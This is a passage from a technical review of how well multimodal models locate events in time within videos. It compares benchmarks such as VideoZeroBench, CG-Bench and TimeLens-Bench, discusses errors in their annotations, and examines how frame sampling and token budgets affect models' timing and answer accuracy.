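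Meng and colleagues tried other thresholds, but only for Gemini-3-Pro at Level 5. Lowering the temporal threshold from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the model's score from 1.0% to 1.8%, or from five questions to nine. Lowering the threshold for boxes as well raised it to 3.4%. If lowering the temporal threshold alone raised Level 4 accuracy in the same proportion, it would go from 8.0% to about 14%, not far below the model's 17.0% for answers alone. Nine questions are far too few to support that estimate, but in many of the Level 4 failures, the model could have given times that would take a viewer to roughly the right place.

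The threshold is reachable, since the same one lowered people's scores by only about four points. However, people had one advantage over the models because they could pause on the exact frame.

The companies' models are hard to compare because they received different input. GPT-5.6-Sol received 96 frames, about seven seconds apart in a video of average length, while the Gemini models received the full video with sound. Meng and colleagues tested part of this difference by giving Gemini-3-Pro up to 384 silent frames instead. It still answered 17.0% of the questions correctly, although it did better on small objects (15.6% instead of 11.7%) and worse on questions about sound (7.4% instead of 25.9%). Full video with sound therefore probably doesn't explain Gemini's lead in answer accuracy. The test didn't measure temporal grounding or limit the model to 96 frames, so the 20-point gap in mIoU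 between Gemini-3.7-Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol may partly reflect the difference in input.

One open model's result looks like a technical problem. Qwen3.5-397B answered slightly more questions correctly than the older Qwen3-VL-235B, yet its mIoU was 3.1% compared with 19.6%. Otsubo, Fujii and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGroundBench*, tested small versions of both families on locating described events in short clips, and Qwen3.5 did better than Qwen3-VL in all five subject areas. Meng and colleagues don't explain the large model's result, but it may have misread its frame times or given its output in the wrong format, either of which would produce a score near zero.

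### Timing across model generations

Gemini's mIoU rose from 27.9% for 2.5-Flash to 42.9% for 3.7-Flash, but nearly all the progress since 2.5-Pro came with 3.7-Flash. Gemini-2.5-Pro got 31.4% and Gemini-3-Pro got 32.0%. At Level 4, those two models passed 36 and 40 questions, while 3.7-Flash passed 71. That jump is much too large to be noise from run to run. When Meng and colleagues ran Gemini-3-Pro five times with some randomness in its output, the standard deviation at Level 4 was 0.35 points, or about two questions.

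OpenAI's models, by contrast, improved mainly in answer accuracy, which more than doubled from 8.0% to 18.8% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6-Sol, while mIoU rose only from 21.9% to 23.1%. A model can therefore get better at answering without getting much better at locating the evidence in time. However, both models were capped at 96 frames, which may have limited how precisely they could locate events.

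Meng and colleagues did not test Gemini 4, GPT-6-Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra, and no scores for these newer models on the benchmark seem to be public. The closest evidence comes from Otsubo and colleagues, who tested GPT-6-Astra and Gemini-3.8-Flash on clips of animals, industrial work, sports, surgery, and traffic or surveillance footage. The clips average only 47 seconds, and the model only has to find an event from its description, not answer a question.

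The trends for the two companies are nearly reversed on these clips. GPT-6-Astra has a higher R@0.3 than GPT-5.6-Sol in all five areas, with the largest gain in surgery (47.7% compared with 32.4%). With the five areas weighted equally, OpenAI's average score rises from 22% for GPT-4o to 39% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 46% for GPT-6-Astra. Google's changes little, from 42% for Gemini-2.5-Pro to 38% for Gemini-3.1-Pro and 41% for Gemini-3.8-Flash.

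One possible reason is that a 47-second clip sampled at one frame per second fits within 96 frames, so a 96-frame cap would no longer hurt GPT models. The subject matter is also very different, and the task involves no questions. Results on these clips may not predict GPT-6-Astra's score on eleven-minute videos, and each new Gemini model may not be better at timing than the last.

### What correct times would fix

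Levels 1 and 2 give some idea of how much accuracy models lose because they fail to find when the evidence appears. At both levels, the model receives the full video and the prompt states the times of the evidence. At Level 1, the prompt also gives the positions of the relevant objects. In a second experiment on three models, Meng and colleagues changed the video instead of the prompt. They first showed only the evidence segments, then cropped those segments to the relevant part of the picture. They kept the total amount of visual input about the same throughout. The table gives answer accuracy, with a dash where they did not run the test.

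| Model | No help | Times in prompt | Evidence segments only | Times and positions in prompt | Cropped evidence segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 24.8% | 33.0% | – | 40.0% | – |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 18.8% | 22.2% | – | 32.0% | – |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 17.0% | 20.6% | 21.6% | 23.6% | 41.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 16.4% | 21.0% | 21.0% | 25.2% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 9.6% | 21.4% | – | 28.4% | – |
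| Qwen3-VL-4B | 7.8% | 16.6% | 11.6% | 22.2% | 18.0% |

When given the correct times, Gemini-3.7-Flash answered a net 41 more questions correctly, but it still got 335 of the 500 wrong. Gemini-2.5-Flash didn't improve, going from 11.4% to 11.2%. So for most of these questions, not knowing when to look can't be the only obstacle.

Gemini-3-Pro apparently also needs a closer view of small objects. Showing it only the evidence segments raised its accuracy by 4.6 points, about as much as telling it the times did. Cropping to the annotated objects added almost 20 points more. These objects take up 6.8% of the frame on average, so cropping lets the model use far more of its visual tokens on them. It also removes everything else in the picture, which must help with counting. Telling the model where the objects were, in words and coordinates, raised its accuracy to no more than 23.6%. Even with cropping,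 it answered 59% of the questions wrongly.

The whole 24-point gain depends on good timing, because a system can't crop to the right part of the picture until it has found the right moment. The figures therefore can't be split into five points for timing and twenty for close inspection. Finding the moment helps little if the model then looks at it in low detail, but it could help a great deal if the model can zoom in.

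The open models' large gains from times in the prompt should be interpreted with caution. Qwen3-VL-4B went from 7.8% to 16.6% when the prompt listed the times of the relevant segments, but only to 11.6% when it was given just those segments. If the list had helped only by directing the model to the right footage, removing the other footage should have worked at least as well. One explanation is that the model needed context from outside the segments. Another is that the list reveals part of the answer. For example, if a question asks how often something happens and the prompt lists three intervals, three is a good guess. Meng and colleagues don't break these gains down by type of question, so this second explanation is only a possibility. If it is correct, Levels 1 and 2 overstate how much a model would gain from finding the evidence itself.

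### Results on shorter and longer videos

Two other benchmarks score answers and times together, one using videos of about two minutes and the other using videos of about half an hour. Their published results mostly cover older models.

*V-STaR* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on videos averaging 110 seconds. For each video, a model answers a "what" question and then a "when" question, which already contains the correct answer to the first. For example, the first question is what Leonard, a TV character, looks at when he talks to his friends, and the second is when he looks at his laptop while talking to them. The prompt also gives the video's length and the time of every sampled frame (*Supplementary Materials for V-STaR*). The model therefore only has to locate a described event, which should be easier than working out what counts as evidence.

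GPT-4o answered 60.8% of the "what" questions correctly, but only 15.1% when its predicted time span also had to reach a temporal IoU of 0.3 with the correct one. Gemini-2-Flash fell from 53.0% to 19.7%. Both models located the evidence poorly. Always answering "the entire video" would give an mIoU of 19.3% on this benchmark, while GPT-4o scored 16.7% and Gemini-2-Flash scored 24.5%.

On short videos, a predicted span that covers the whole video can pass the temporal IoU threshold. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, a boy holds a phone from 24 to 49 seconds in a 56-second video. A prediction covering all 56 seconds has a temporal IoU of 0.44. On an eleven-minute video, predicting the whole video would score below 0.04 for an event of the same length.

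V-STaR also includes some videos of up to an hour, but Cheng and colleagues made many of its longer ones by inserting a short clip into unrelated footage. The average of Gemini-2-Flash's scores for answers, times and object positions rose from 25.0 on videos under one minute to 37.8 on videos over three minutes, while GPT-4o's fell from 27.5 to 14.9. An out-of-place clip may be easy to spot, which would help a model that can take in the whole video, as Gemini can, but GPT-4o received at most 128 frames.

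As of June 2026, GPT-4o and Gemini-2-Flash were still the only proprietary models on V-STaR Contributors' *V-STaR Leaderboard*. Small open models have since caught up with them. *Generalized CycleGRPO for Fine-Grained Multimodal Understanding and Grounding* (2026) describes a model with about four billion parameters that answered 60.7% of the questions correctly, with an mIoU of about 26%. It started from a version of Open-o3-Video-4B that already scored 59.5% and about 25%. Open-o3-Video-4B is trained to cite times and object positions as it reasons. On VideoZeroBench, it answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly, with an mIoU of 9.7% and a Level 4 accuracy of 0.4%. Success on two-minute videos with fairly obvious events evidently doesn't carry over to longer videos and harder questions.

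*CG-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses much longer videos, 1,219 of them, averaging 27 minutes. It has over 12,000 multiple-choice questions, and the evidence spans average 19 seconds. GPT-4o answered 45.2% correctly, but its score fell to 4.4% (averaged over five temporal IoU thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5) when it also had to give accurate times. It kept about a tenth of its correct answers, compared with a quarter on V-STaR. The two benchmarks use different thresholds and questions, so video length may not be the only reason for the difference.

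Chen and colleagues also measured how much accuracy a model loses when it has to find the evidence itself. They divided its accuracy on the whole video by its accuracy on the evidence alone, and called the ratio the clue recovery rate. GPT-4o answered 45.2% of the questions correctly from the whole video and 58.3% from the evidence alone, so its rate was 77.5%. The rate for people was 97.9%. As with VideoZeroBench, the model loses a good deal of accuracy when it has to search a long video, but it also gets many questions wrong when it is given the right footage.

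People answered 90.3% of the CG-Bench questions correctly, but only 29.8% when their times also had to match. Their mIoU was 35.5%, less than half of what people got on VideoZeroBench. Chen and colleagues had asked annotators to mark intervals that covered several short moments at once, because marking each moment would have cost too much. Two careful viewers could easily choose different intervals under that instruction, so some of GPT-4o's drop from 45.2% to 4.4% probably comes from the annotations. The annotations can't explain the whole drop, since GPT-4o's mIoU was only 5.6%, compared with 35.5% for people.

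## Are the benchmarks' own timings reliable?

The timings are often unreliable in the three short-video datasets that researchers have used most. In December 2025, *TimeLens* reported an audit of Charades-STA, ActivityNet Captions and QVHighlights, which found inaccurate times in about a third of the Charades-STA labels. Some of the failures that researchers measured on these datasets are therefore errors in the labels. Proprietary models score 5 to 18 points higher on the corrected versions but are still far from perfect.

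### What the auditors checked

The audit had rules for queries and their labeled time spans. A query has to describe an event clearly (unlike "the game continues"), and the event has to occur in the video. Two queries for the same video can't describe the same event. A query also shouldn't reveal where to look, as "ending credits" does. The labeled span has to contain all the footage that fits the query and no other footage.

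*TimeLens* calls the procedure "diagnose-then-refine". An annotator watches the video with the sound off and the original times hidden, and decides whether the event happens once, several times or never, or whether the query is too unclear to tell. If it happens once, the annotator pauses the video near each end of the event to mark the times. Otherwise the annotator rewrites the query or picks a new event. In an example from the annotation manual, "a person walking" becomes "a person walking on the crosswalk" if people walk at several points in the video. The same person finds and fixes each error, which is meant to make them less likely to introduce similar errors. A different annotator then checks every item, and batches with too many errors go back.

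The annotators looked for five types of error: events that happen more than once, events that never happen, duplicate queries, unclear queries and inaccurate times. In Charades-STA, 20.6% of samples have duplicate queries and 34.9% have inaccurate times. Duplicate queries make the same event count more than once in the average, but they don't make a correct prediction look wrong.

The corrected collection, TimeLens-Bench, has 9,404 queries about 4,279 videos that average 108 seconds. The annotators rewrote 69% of the queries and changed only the times for the rest.

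### How a correct prediction can score badly

*Towards Agentic Video Corpus Moment Retrieval* (Xu, Wu et al., 2026) gives an example of a label with loose boundaries. In a Charades clip, a woman enters a bathroom with a mug. The original label for this event runs from 0.4 to 9.2 seconds. A person who later marked the same event chose 1.4 to 5.8 seconds, and GPT-6-Luna, an OpenAI model, chose 2.6 to 4.6. The model's span lies inside both of the others, but its temporal IoU is 0.23 with the original label and 0.45 with the person's span. At a threshold of 0.3, the model's prediction therefore fails against the original label but passes against the person's span.

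Gao and colleagues copied the times in Charades-STA from existing activity labels, which tend to include a few seconds before and after the action, so many Charades-STA labels do too.

A repeated event can do more damage. Suppose a person walks across a room at 3 to 8 seconds and again at 20 to 26 seconds, but the label marks only the first walk. A model that answers 20 to 26 gets an IoU of zero, the same as if it had chosen an empty room. *Universal Video Temporal Grounding with Generative Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2025) attributes most of its model's failures on ActivityNet Captions to labels of this kind. Annotators wrote the captions in the order of the video, so they tended to overlook events that came back later. (The model's own developers made this diagnosis, and they give no count.)

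Bad labels can also reward wrong answers. In another Charades clip, the query is about eating a sandwich, but the label covers someone drinking from a cup. GPT-6-Luna also chose the drinking scene. When Xu and colleagues widened the model's predicted span by two seconds on each side, the span's IoU with the label rose from 0.07 to 0.54, even though people place the eating later in the video.

### People disagree with the old labels

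In *Uncovering Hidden Challenges in Query-Based Video Moment Retrieval*, Otani, Nakashima and colleagues (2020) had five people mark the times again for 1,000 queries from Charades-STA and 1,288 from ActivityNet Captions. A randomly chosen person's times had an IoU above 0.5 with the original label for only 42.8% of the Charades-STA queries and 35.4% of the ActivityNet Captions queries. The labels could be bad, or the queries could be too vague for anyone to agree on.

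Xu and colleagues used the same data to compare the two explanations. On Charades-STA, one person's span reached an IoU of 0.5 with the median of the other four people's spans 67.2% of the time, but with the original label only 44.0%. On ActivityNet Captions, the figures were 52.0% and 35.1%. The Charades-STA labels were also longer, with a median of 7.1 seconds compared with 4.2 for the people's spans. The labels are worse than a typical person's answer on both datasets, but people also disagree with each other a lot, especially on ActivityNet Captions.

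The same paper measures how far the *TimeLens* corrections moved the boundaries, using only queries whose wording stayed the same. The original and corrected spans had an IoU of at least 0.5 for 36.1% of 872 Charades-STA queries and 50.2% of 1,314 ActivityNet Captions queries. A model that predicted every corrected span exactly would therefore score an R@0.5 of only 36.1% on those Charades-STA queries under the old labels.

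A model can score much higher under the old labels just by padding its answers. Widening GPT-6-Luna's spans by two seconds on each side raised its R@0.5 on the 872 queries from 26.4% to 74.5% under the old labels, but barely changed it under the corrected ones (41.7% to 41.6%).

Another problem with ActivityNet Captions is that a model can often guess the times without the video. Given only the query and the video's length, GPT-6-Luna had an R@0.5 of 22.9%. With the video, it scored about 30% on a different sample of queries. On Charades-STA, it scored only 0.8% without the video.

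### How the rankings changed

The table shows mIoU on the original Charades-STA and on the corrected version. Clips average 30 seconds in both. The open models' scores on the original version come from their developers' papers, and *TimeLens* measured the rest.

| Model | Original labels | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 34.6% | 52.8% |
| GPT-4o | 34.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-5 | 28.4% | 40.5% |
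| VideoChat-R1-7B (open) | 60.8% | 33.7% |
| Time-R1-7B (open) | 58.1% | 36.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (open) | 43.6% | 39.3% |

VideoChat-R1-7B went from 26 points ahead of Gemini-2.5-Pro to 19 points behind it. VideoChat-R1 and Time-R1 were both trained for temporal grounding, which can teach a model the habits of a dataset's annotators. Xu and colleagues found this pattern in VideoSearch-R1, an open model trained on Charades labels. On 196 queries, its R@0.5 was 63.3% with the original times and 35.7% with the corrected ones.

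The fall for Qwen2.5-VL-7B is less certain. Its developers reported the original score of 43.6%. When *TimeLens* tested the model on both versions, its R@0.5 barely changed (38.2% and 37.8%). Its mIoU rose on the other two datasets, from 26.4% to 31.4% on ActivityNet Captions and from 27.4% to 31.6% on QVHighlights.

The reversal is also weaker outside Charades-STA. On ActivityNet Captions, Time-R1-7B went from 3 points ahead of Gemini-2.5-Flash before the corrections to 19 points behind after them, but Gemini-2.5-Flash was already well ahead of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On QVHighlights, Gemini-2.5-Flash was well ahead of Qwen2.5-VL-7B both before and after the corrections.

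These comparisons change most of the queries as well as the times, so they don't isolate the effect of the times. A query like "a person walking on the crosswalk" may be easier to locate than "a person walking", even with perfect labels for both. The tests on unchanged queries confirm that the boundaries alone make a large difference.

### When models write the labels

Labeling by hand gets expensive when videos last for hours. For ExtremeWhenBench, whose videos average 76 minutes, Seo and Kim had models do most of the work, at a total cost of about $200 in API fees. The main steps were:

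1. Qwen3-VL-8B captioned one frame per second.
2. GPT-5-mini grouped the captions into events with rough start and end times, without seeing any images.
3. GPT-5.1 compared each event with 64 frames from a window that extended five seconds beyond the proposed start and end. It rejected 3.3% of the events and refined the times of 20.6% of those it kept.
4. GPT-5-mini removed repeated events, using only their descriptions, and wrote a question about each remaining event.
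5. GPT-5.4 scored the questions while looking at frames from around the events. This left 2,375 questions.
6. Seo and Kim inspected 164 suspicious questions themselves and dropped 102, leaving 2,273.

The boundary check in step 3 is fairly fine-grained. For a nine-second event, it covers a 19-second window with frames about 0.3 seconds apart. GPT-5.1 can therefore detect when a caption describes something that isn't there or places an event's start two seconds too early. But if the event began ten seconds before the proposed start, the frames don't show its beginning. The 20.6% measures only how often GPT-5.1 changed the proposed times. Seo and Kim don't compare its times with ones marked by people, so the error rate of the final labels is unknown.

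The boundary check also doesn't look for the same event elsewhere in the video. Step 4 does, but it counts two events as duplicates only if their descriptions match in at least three respects, such as the person, the action and the setting. It can miss a repeat if the captions described it differently or left it out. In step 5, GPT-5.4 looked for other moments that would answer the question equally well, but it received only frames from a group of neighboring events. For example, one question asks when a man jumps from a boat into the ocean and then snorkels. If he did it again forty minutes later, all of these checks could miss it.

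The human review covered only a small share of the questions. To choose them, Seo and Kim used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, and inspected the questions for which none of CLIP's ten best matches covered the labeled span. They dropped 62% of these. The rate of bad labels is presumably much lower among the other 2,211 questions, but no person inspected those, and they make up 97% of the released benchmark. (The review also removed some questions that CLIP got wrong, which slightly favors CLIP when Seo and Kim test it against other models. At most this affects about 4% of the questions.)

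Small boundary errors can't explain scores close to zero, because a perfect prediction still has an IoU of 0.64 when a nine-second label is two seconds late. Unlabeled repeats of an event can produce such scores, because a model that finds a repeat appears to have searched the wrong part of the video. Seo and Kim made unlabeled repeats less common with their checks, but don't estimate how often they still occur.

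### How much of the weakness remains

The table gives mIoU on the three corrected datasets, with the average video length in brackets. The scores for the two newest models come from *FinishStrong* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Charades (30 s) | ActivityNet (135 s) | QVHighlights (150 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 52.8% | 58.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5 | 40.5% | 42.9% | 56.8% |
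| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (open) | 39.3% | 31.4% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 55.2% | 57.4% | 66.6% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 61.1% | 59.7% | 67.9% |

The scores seem to be reproducible. *Temporal Weight Surgery* (2026) retested two open models and came within half a point of the published results. GPT-5 may have been at a disadvantage on videos over 80 seconds, because *TimeLens* packed four frames into each image. But on the 30-second clips, GPT-5 received each frame as a separate image and still scored 12 points below Gemini-2.5-Pro.

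For the proprietary models scored on both versions of a dataset, the corrections closed between 11% and 28% of the gap to a perfect mIoU, so most of the gap remained. The result is similar for unchanged queries. After the corrections, GPT-6-Luna still fell short of an IoU of 0.5 on 58% of these queries in Charades and 47% in ActivityNet.

A perfect score is too high a standard, though, since people don't agree perfectly either. On the corrected Charades clips, Gemini-3.8-Flash scores 86.5% at R@0.3, 71.9% at R@0.5 and 40.1% at R@0.7. When Xu and colleagues compared one person's spans with those of the other four on the original queries, the scores were 67.2% at R@0.5 and 37.6% at R@0.7. People would probably agree more on the corrected queries, which are clearer, but there seems to be no published human score on them. Even so, much of the best model's remaining error on 30-second clips could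 be ordinary disagreement about where an event starts and ends.

Bad timing labels aren't a plausible explanation for the results on longer videos. On VideoZeroBench's eleven-minute videos, people's mIoU was 74%, compared with 43% for the best model. If bad labels were the main cause of the model's low score, people should have scored badly too.

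## How does the number of sampled frames affect timing?

More frames usually improve timing, but only up to a point. On short clips, the gains stop at roughly two to four frames per second. On hour-long videos, they continue up to the largest frame budget in Seo and Kim's tests, yet the model's mIoU was only 0.11 with about four frames inside a typical event. Missing frames therefore explain part of the failure on long videos, but not most of it. Tests that score answers instead of times show mixed results.

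### How often sampling misses an event

Suppose software takes N evenly spaced frames from a video that lasts T seconds, so the frames are T/N seconds apart. An event that lasts at least that long must contain a frame. A shorter event can fall into the gap between two frames. If it is equally likely to start at any point, its chance of containing a frame is its length d divided by the gap:

$$P = \min\left(1, \frac{dN}{T}\right)$$

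The typical event in ExtremeWhenBench lasts nine seconds, and the average video lasts 75.7 minutes, or 4,542 seconds. The table applies the formula to these figures and adds the mIoU that Seo and Kim measured for Qwen3.5-9B at each frame budget except 64 frames, for which they didn't report a score.

| Frames | Gap between frames | Chance that a 9-second event contains a frame | Qwen3.5-9B's mIoU |
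|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 71.0 s | 13% | – |
| 128 | 35.5 s | 25% | 0.022 |
| 256 | 17.7 s | 51% | 0.033 |
| 512 | 8.9 s | 100% | 0.047 |
| 768 | 5.9 s | 100% | 0.053 |
| 1,024 | 4.4 s | 100% | 0.068 |
| 2,048 | 2.2 s | 100% | 0.110 |

At 128 frames, three quarters of these events don't appear in the model's input. A model that located the other quarter perfectly and scored zero on the rest would get an mIoU of about 0.25, more than ten times what Qwen3.5-9B got. It might do a little better by inference, since frames of a man snorkeling suggest that he jumped into the water shortly before. With 512 frames or more, every nine-second event contains at least one frame, but Qwen3.5-9B's score is still below 0.05.

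Gaps between frames also blur the start and end of an event. At 768 frames, a nine-second event contains one or two frames. A model that correctly identified those frames and placed each boundary halfway to the nearest frame outside the event would predict a span of 5.9 or 11.8 seconds. Its temporal IoU would be about 0.66 or 0.76, with an average of 0.71. At 2,048 frames, the same method would average about 0.88. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.053 at 768 frames and 0.110 at 2,048, so blurred boundaries can't explain most of the shortfall either.

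These calculations assume a typical event in an average video, but event and video lengths vary across the benchmark. Half of its events last nine seconds or less, and its longest video runs for about nine hours. In that video, even 2,048 frames are 16 seconds apart and would miss a nine-second event more than 40% of the time. This is probably one reason the score kept rising after 512 frames, even though the average case already had full coverage. Another may be that a single frame is easy to overlook or hard to interpret, while four frames show the action in progress.

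Seo and Kim describe the bottleneck for these models as context coverage, since a model can't locate an event in frames it never received. This explanation fits the smallest frame budgets best. Qwen3.5-9B was still improving at 2,048 frames, so a larger budget would probably help further. But at that budget, its predictions still had an IoU below 0.05 for 1,817 of the 2,273 queries, and most of these appear to be search failures.

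Other models had trouble using more frames. InternVL3.5-8B, an open model, scored 0.003 with 128 frames and zero with 256, because its context window (the number of tokens it can take in at once) was too small. GPT-5.4 scored 0.013 with 64 frames and 0.042 with 512. At 512 frames, 50.7% of its outputs contained no readable times and counted as zero. The rest must have averaged about 0.085, so the extra frames apparently helped GPT-5.4 find events but also made it more likely to produce unusable output.

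### The same spacing in a 30-second clip

Frame spacing does not appear to be the main problem, because Qwen3.5-9B did much worse on long videos than on short ones when the frames were about equally far apart. In Seo and Kim's tests on Charades-STA, it got an mIoU of 0.514 with 16 frames from a 30-second clip, spaced 1.9 seconds apart. On ExtremeWhenBench's 76-minute videos, it got 0.110 with 2,048 frames, spaced 2.2 seconds apart. The comparison is rough, but the events in the two benchmarks are about equally long.

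The comparison is imperfect because the queries differ and because predicting "the entire video" would score about 0.27 on the short clips and almost nothing on the long ones. Still, the model received a similar number of frames of each event and scored about a fifth as much on the long videos. The large amount of other footage seems to be a much bigger problem than the spacing of the frames.

On the short clips, Qwen3.5-9B also stopped improving early:

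| Frames per 30-second clip | Gap between frames | Qwen3.5-9B's mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.5 s | 0.299 |
| 16 | 1.9 s | 0.514 |
| 64 | 0.5 s | 0.579 |
| 128 | 0.2 s | 0.575 |
| 256 | 0.1 s | 0.557 |

With four frames, the model scored barely higher than it would have by answering "entire video." Performance peaked at 64 frames, about two per second, and fell only slightly with more. Because the events last eight seconds and the labels are loose, more precise boundaries would improve the score little, even if the model could use extra frames to find them.

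Fan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *GroundVTS*, found a peak at nearly the same rate for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same dataset. They varied the rate from 0.2 to 3.0 frames per second while keeping everything else fixed. The model did poorly below one frame per second, reached its best mIoU of 47.8% at 2.0 to 2.4, and then dropped sharply. (Elsewhere in the paper, they list the model at only 22.1% on this dataset, so the shape of the curve is more informative than its height.)

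Fan and colleagues conclude that redundant frames dilute the useful ones. That may be right for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but Qwen3.5-9B lost only two points when given four times as many frames as it needed. Another possible explanation is that a model does best at the frame rate it usually gets. Qwen2.5-VL's default is two frames per second, according to the settings that Nagrani and colleagues list.

The best rate also depends on the task. *FitAQA* (2026) tests whether models can assess videos of people exercising, including finding the seconds in which someone makes a mistake. Qwen3.5-27B got better at finding these moments as the rate rose from one to four frames per second, reaching an mIoU of 37.6%, then got worse at eight. But its F1 score for judging the exercise, which penalizes both missed and false detections, fell from 50.4% at one frame per second to 43.1% at eight. A single frame rate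 may therefore not suit a question that asks both what went wrong and when.

Adding frames stopped helping sooner for a much smaller model. *How Should Video LLMs Output Time?* (2026) tested SmolVLM2-2.2B on Charades-STA with 8 to 64 frames. When the model wrote its times as text, its mIoU leveled off early and slipped to 20.5% at 64 frames, the frame count at which Qwen3.5-9B did best. Its mIoU did not level off early with the other output methods tested, so the number of frames a model can use may depend partly on how it expresses time.

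These studies all measure overlap with a labeled span, not error in seconds, and apart from Seo and Kim's hour-scale test, they mostly use short clips. Two frames per second is not necessarily the right setting for long videos. At that rate, a 76-minute video would yield about 9,100 frames, more than four times the largest budget Seo and Kim tried.

### What extra frames cost

Every frame takes up part of the model's context window. For Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models, Google's *Media resolution* guide gives a cost of 70 tokens per frame at the default setting and 280 at high resolution. Audio adds 25 tokens per second. (Google's *Video understanding* guide has slightly different figures of 66 and 258 tokens per frame and 32 per second for audio.)

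By default, Gemini models receive one frame per second. A user can change the rate, and Google warns that the default may miss details in videos with rapid motion. The table shows how much video would fit in a one-million-token context window at different settings, using the figures for Gemini 3 and 4. These amounts leave no room for the question, timestamps and answer.

| Frames per second | Tokens per frame | Tokens per second, with audio | Longest video |
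|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 95 | 2.9 hours |
| 1 | 280 | 305 | 55 minutes |
| 2 | 70 | 165 | 1.7 hours |
| 5 | 70 | 375 | 44 minutes |
| 5 | 280 | 1,425 | 12 minutes |

The first two rows agree with Google's limits of about three hours at low resolution and one hour at high resolution. An average ExtremeWhenBench video would take about 430,000 tokens at the default settings and nearly 1.4 million at high resolution, too many to fit in the context window.

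For a nine-hour video, the audio alone would use about 810,000 tokens. The remaining space would hold about 2,700 low-resolution frames, or one every 12 seconds. Dropping the audio would make room for more frames but remove the speech, which is sometimes the easiest way to find a moment.

Lowering the resolution to save tokens can make small details harder to identify. On VideoZeroBench, Gemini-3-Pro answered far more questions correctly when it got a closer view of the relevant objects. A low-resolution frame may therefore capture the right moment but lack the detail the model needs to read a jersey number. More frames help with brief events and more tokens per frame help with small objects, but some questions involve both brief events and small objects.

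Researchers often get around limits on the number of images by packing several frames into each one. Seo and Kim gave GPT-5.4 its 64 frames as a single image, an eight-by-eight grid of thumbnails. *RVG-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for temporal grounding with sound and images, puts fewer frames in each image. For videos over 80 seconds, it gives GPT-5.5 up to 50 images, each containing four frames taken a second apart.

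Such limits make it hard to compare models fairly, because any difference between their scores could come partly from the input. Under the *RVG-Bench* settings, GPT-5.5 would receive 180 frames of a three-minute video, packed into 45 images. Qwen3-VL would receive 360 separate frames, and VideoChat-R1 would receive 32, almost six seconds apart. A two-second event would have about a one-in-three chance of appearing in VideoChat-R1's input, while the other two models would always receive at least one frame of it.

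The frame count can also overstate how much timing information a model gets. *Temporal Weight Surgery* notes that Qwen3-VL's software groups frames in pairs and gives each pair one timestamp, so 448 frames carry only 224 timestamps. In a 76-minute video, the frames would be about ten seconds apart and the timestamps about twenty. Some errors are unrelated to spacing. For example, TimeLens-8B, a model built on Qwen3-VL, can drop a digit from times past 1,000 seconds.

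Frames can be sampled unevenly. Several recent Gemini models have a mode in which the model chooses which parts of a video to load and at what frame rate.

### Effects on answers

Tests of answer accuracy suggest whether models can use more frames, but they are only indirect evidence about timing. With more frames, a model can answer better without getting better at locating the relevant part of the video.

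MINERVA's videos average 12 minutes. All three models that Nagrani and colleagues tested on them with two different frame counts did better with more frames. Each model also received a transcript.

| Model | Accuracy with 64 frames | Accuracy with more frames |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.7% | 45.5% (250 frames) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.9% | 53.5% (256 frames) |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.0% | 35.1% (up to 768 frames) |

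In a 12-minute video, 64 frames are about 11 seconds apart and 256 are about three seconds apart. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash improved by nearly six points with this increase in frames, while Qwen2.5-VL gained only two points from a much larger increase. Gemini 2.0 Flash leveled off near 256 frames and did slightly worse with 2,048, so the number of frames was apparently not what limited it on this benchmark.

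Removing the transcript also lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's score. At 256 frames, the score fell by nearly four points, to only about two points above its score with 64 frames and a transcript. For some questions, knowing what people say at a given moment is apparently a reasonable substitute for seeing more of the video.

Nagrani and colleagues also tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro makes better use of extra frames when its thinking mode is on, which lets it reason before answering. They concluded that thinking helps more as the number of frames grows:

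| Frames | Thinking off | Thinking on | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 63.1% | 64.7% | 1.6 points |
| 512 | 62.3% | 66.0% | 3.7 points |
| 1,024 | 63.9% | 66.2% | 2.3 points |

The gain from thinking was larger at the two higher frame budgets than at the lowest, but it peaked at 512 frames. With 1,515 questions, a gain of 1.6 points is about 24 questions and a gain of 2.3 points is about 35, and the difference between them could easily be chance. The evidence that thinking helps at each budget is stronger than the evidence that it helps more as the number of frames grows. Quadrupling the number of frames raised accuracy by only 0.8 points without thinking and 1.5 points with it.

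Meng and colleagues found no consistent benefit from raising the maximum number of frames for two Qwen3-VL models on VideoZeroBench, whose videos average 11 minutes. The first four settings sampled one frame per second up to the maximum, and the last sampled two per second.

| Maximum frames | Gap in an average video | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 13.9 s | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| 96 | 6.9 s | 8.8% | 10.4% |
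| 192 | 3.5 s | 7.0% | 8.6% |
| 384 | 1.7 s | 7.8% | 9.6% |
| 768 | 0.9 s | 7.0% | 10.0% |

Both models did best with 96 frames, but the differences are too small to be a good reason to prefer that number. The larger model answered 52 of the 500 questions correctly with 96 frames and 50 with 768. The smaller model's best and worst results differ by only nine questions.

The lack of any upward trend is more surprising. Over 40% of the questions depend on a single frame. If the relevant detail is visible for one second, 96 frames would capture it only about 14% of the time, while 768 would always capture it. Either the models can't pick out the right frame among hundreds, or they can't read the detail in it.

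The test is also poorly suited to detecting an improvement, because the Qwen3-VL models give few correct answers and many of those may be guesses. A stronger model might benefit from frames that these two can't use.

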